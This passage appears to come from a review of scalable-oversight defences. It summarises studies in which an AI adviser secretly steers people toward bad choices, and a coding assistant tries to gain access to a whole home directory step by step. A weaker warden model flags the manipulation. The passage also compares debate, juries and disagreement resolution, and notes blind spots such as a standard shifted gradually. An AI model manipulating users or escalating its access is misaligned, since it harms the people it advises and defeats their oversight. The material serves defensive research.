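A judge who talks to an adviser alone could also get help from a third party who reads the conversation. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested this with 120 people, each of whom made four decisions while talking to an AI adviser. In two of the four, the adviser secretly tried to get the person to make a bad choice, such as hiring the weaker candidate. For some participants, a second, weaker model, the warden, read the conversation and sent them private warnings of possible manipulation, but it couldn't block messages.

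People made the choice the dishonest adviser wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Some would presumably have made the bad choice anyway, so the first figure overstates the adviser's influence, but the drop is large. The warden helped least in the hiring decision, where the 19-point drop could be due to chance. In a much larger set of simulated conversations, with models in place of people, wardens cut the adviser's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%.

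In one of the four decisions, a coding assistant helped the participant set up a website and tried to get access to their entire home directory. This comes closer to a staged argument than almost anything else in this literature. Participants made decisions about access during the chat instead of once at the end, and the warden reduced the assistant's success by 39 points. The experiment didn't include an assistant that asked for full access at the start, so the result doesn't show how much the gradual approach contributed.

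The warden also made people less willing to follow good advice. When the adviser was honest, they chose correctly 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. An honest adviser presenting 20 true steps might well look just as suspicious.

Whether the warden is worth using depends on how common dishonest advisers are. If avoiding a bad choice does as much good as losing a good choice does harm, the warden does more good than harm only when at least one adviser in five is dishonest. If wrongly removing an alarm is 100 times as bad as wrongly keeping one, it is enough for one adviser in 400 to be dishonest.

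### Getting advisers to find the point they disagree on

In debate, neither model may concede, so the judge always has to settle a dispute between two expert models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the models change their answers. Two models that start with different answers look for the crux, meaning the premise, inference or smaller question that their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's. If they still disagree at the end, the judge chooses.

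In the cooling alarm example, the two AIs might find that they disagree only about whether the second sensor has its own power supply. An electrician could check that in ten minutes, so the engineer wouldn't have to judge 20 steps.

On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. But much of the gain may come from the advisers correcting each other before the judge acts. The paper's own analysis implies that once the advisers usually agree, accuracy depends mainly on them and very little on the judge.

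That is a risk if one of them is dishonest. The researchers assume that both models try to find the truth, and say that otherwise their method and debate are similarly vulnerable. Even honest advisers can fall into what the researchers call an "agreement trap", where both settle on the wrong answer. A staged argument could cause this. If the adviser's 20 steps convince the second AI, the engineer hears that two experts agree and has no dispute left to examine. And if a false step is too well hidden for either AI to find, neither can identify it as the crux.

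### How the defences compare

None of these defences has faced a direct test against staged arguments. The last column of the table gives the closest test of each.

| Defence | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate rules that limit small errors | Doubts that add up, and false steps nobody can find | Rejects true conclusions that have only fragile arguments | Mostly mathematical proofs |
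| Separate check of the conclusion | Any of the four, if the checker knows the subject | A second judge, and a review of each conflict | People judging AI answers, but not staged arguments |
| One judge per step | Commitment to earlier answers | Nobody follows the whole argument | Ought's film reviews, with about four steps per argument |
| Specialised judges | Hidden premises and made-up sources | Rewriting every argument, with 80 of 185 answers left uncertified | 95 proofs with deliberate errors |
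| Jury | Mistakes that judges don't share | Several verdicts on each question | Votes after ordinary debates |
| Warden | Steering during a conversation | 8.6 points fewer right choices with an honest adviser | 120 people, including the staged requests for file access |
| Disagreement resolution | Disputes too broad for the judge | A second adviser, who must be honest | Expert-level questions with cooperative advisers |

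No defence in the table specifically addresses a standard that shifts a little at a time. Checking the conclusion separately can catch the shift, but only if the checker compares the latest setting with the original one. The other defences mostly examine one argument or one conversation, and an adviser who asks for one degree a month never asks for the whole change in either.

The defences also differ in whether anyone looks beyond what the adviser presented. A judge of one step can't notice a missing fact, and a jury that hears only the adviser's 20 steps probably won't either. An opponent in a debate or a reviewer who inspects the pipe might notice it.

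If an overseer can run only two checks, the evidence favours using two different kinds. Combining the small models in *SLMJury* added almost nothing because they judged in the same way and failed on the same questions. Saldivar and Slivinski found much less overlap between the errors of judges that check single steps and judges that check whole solutions. Of the problems that at least one method got wrong, both methods failed on only 14% to 36%. For the cooling alarm, one engineer would check the steps and another would consider what could go wrong without the alarm.
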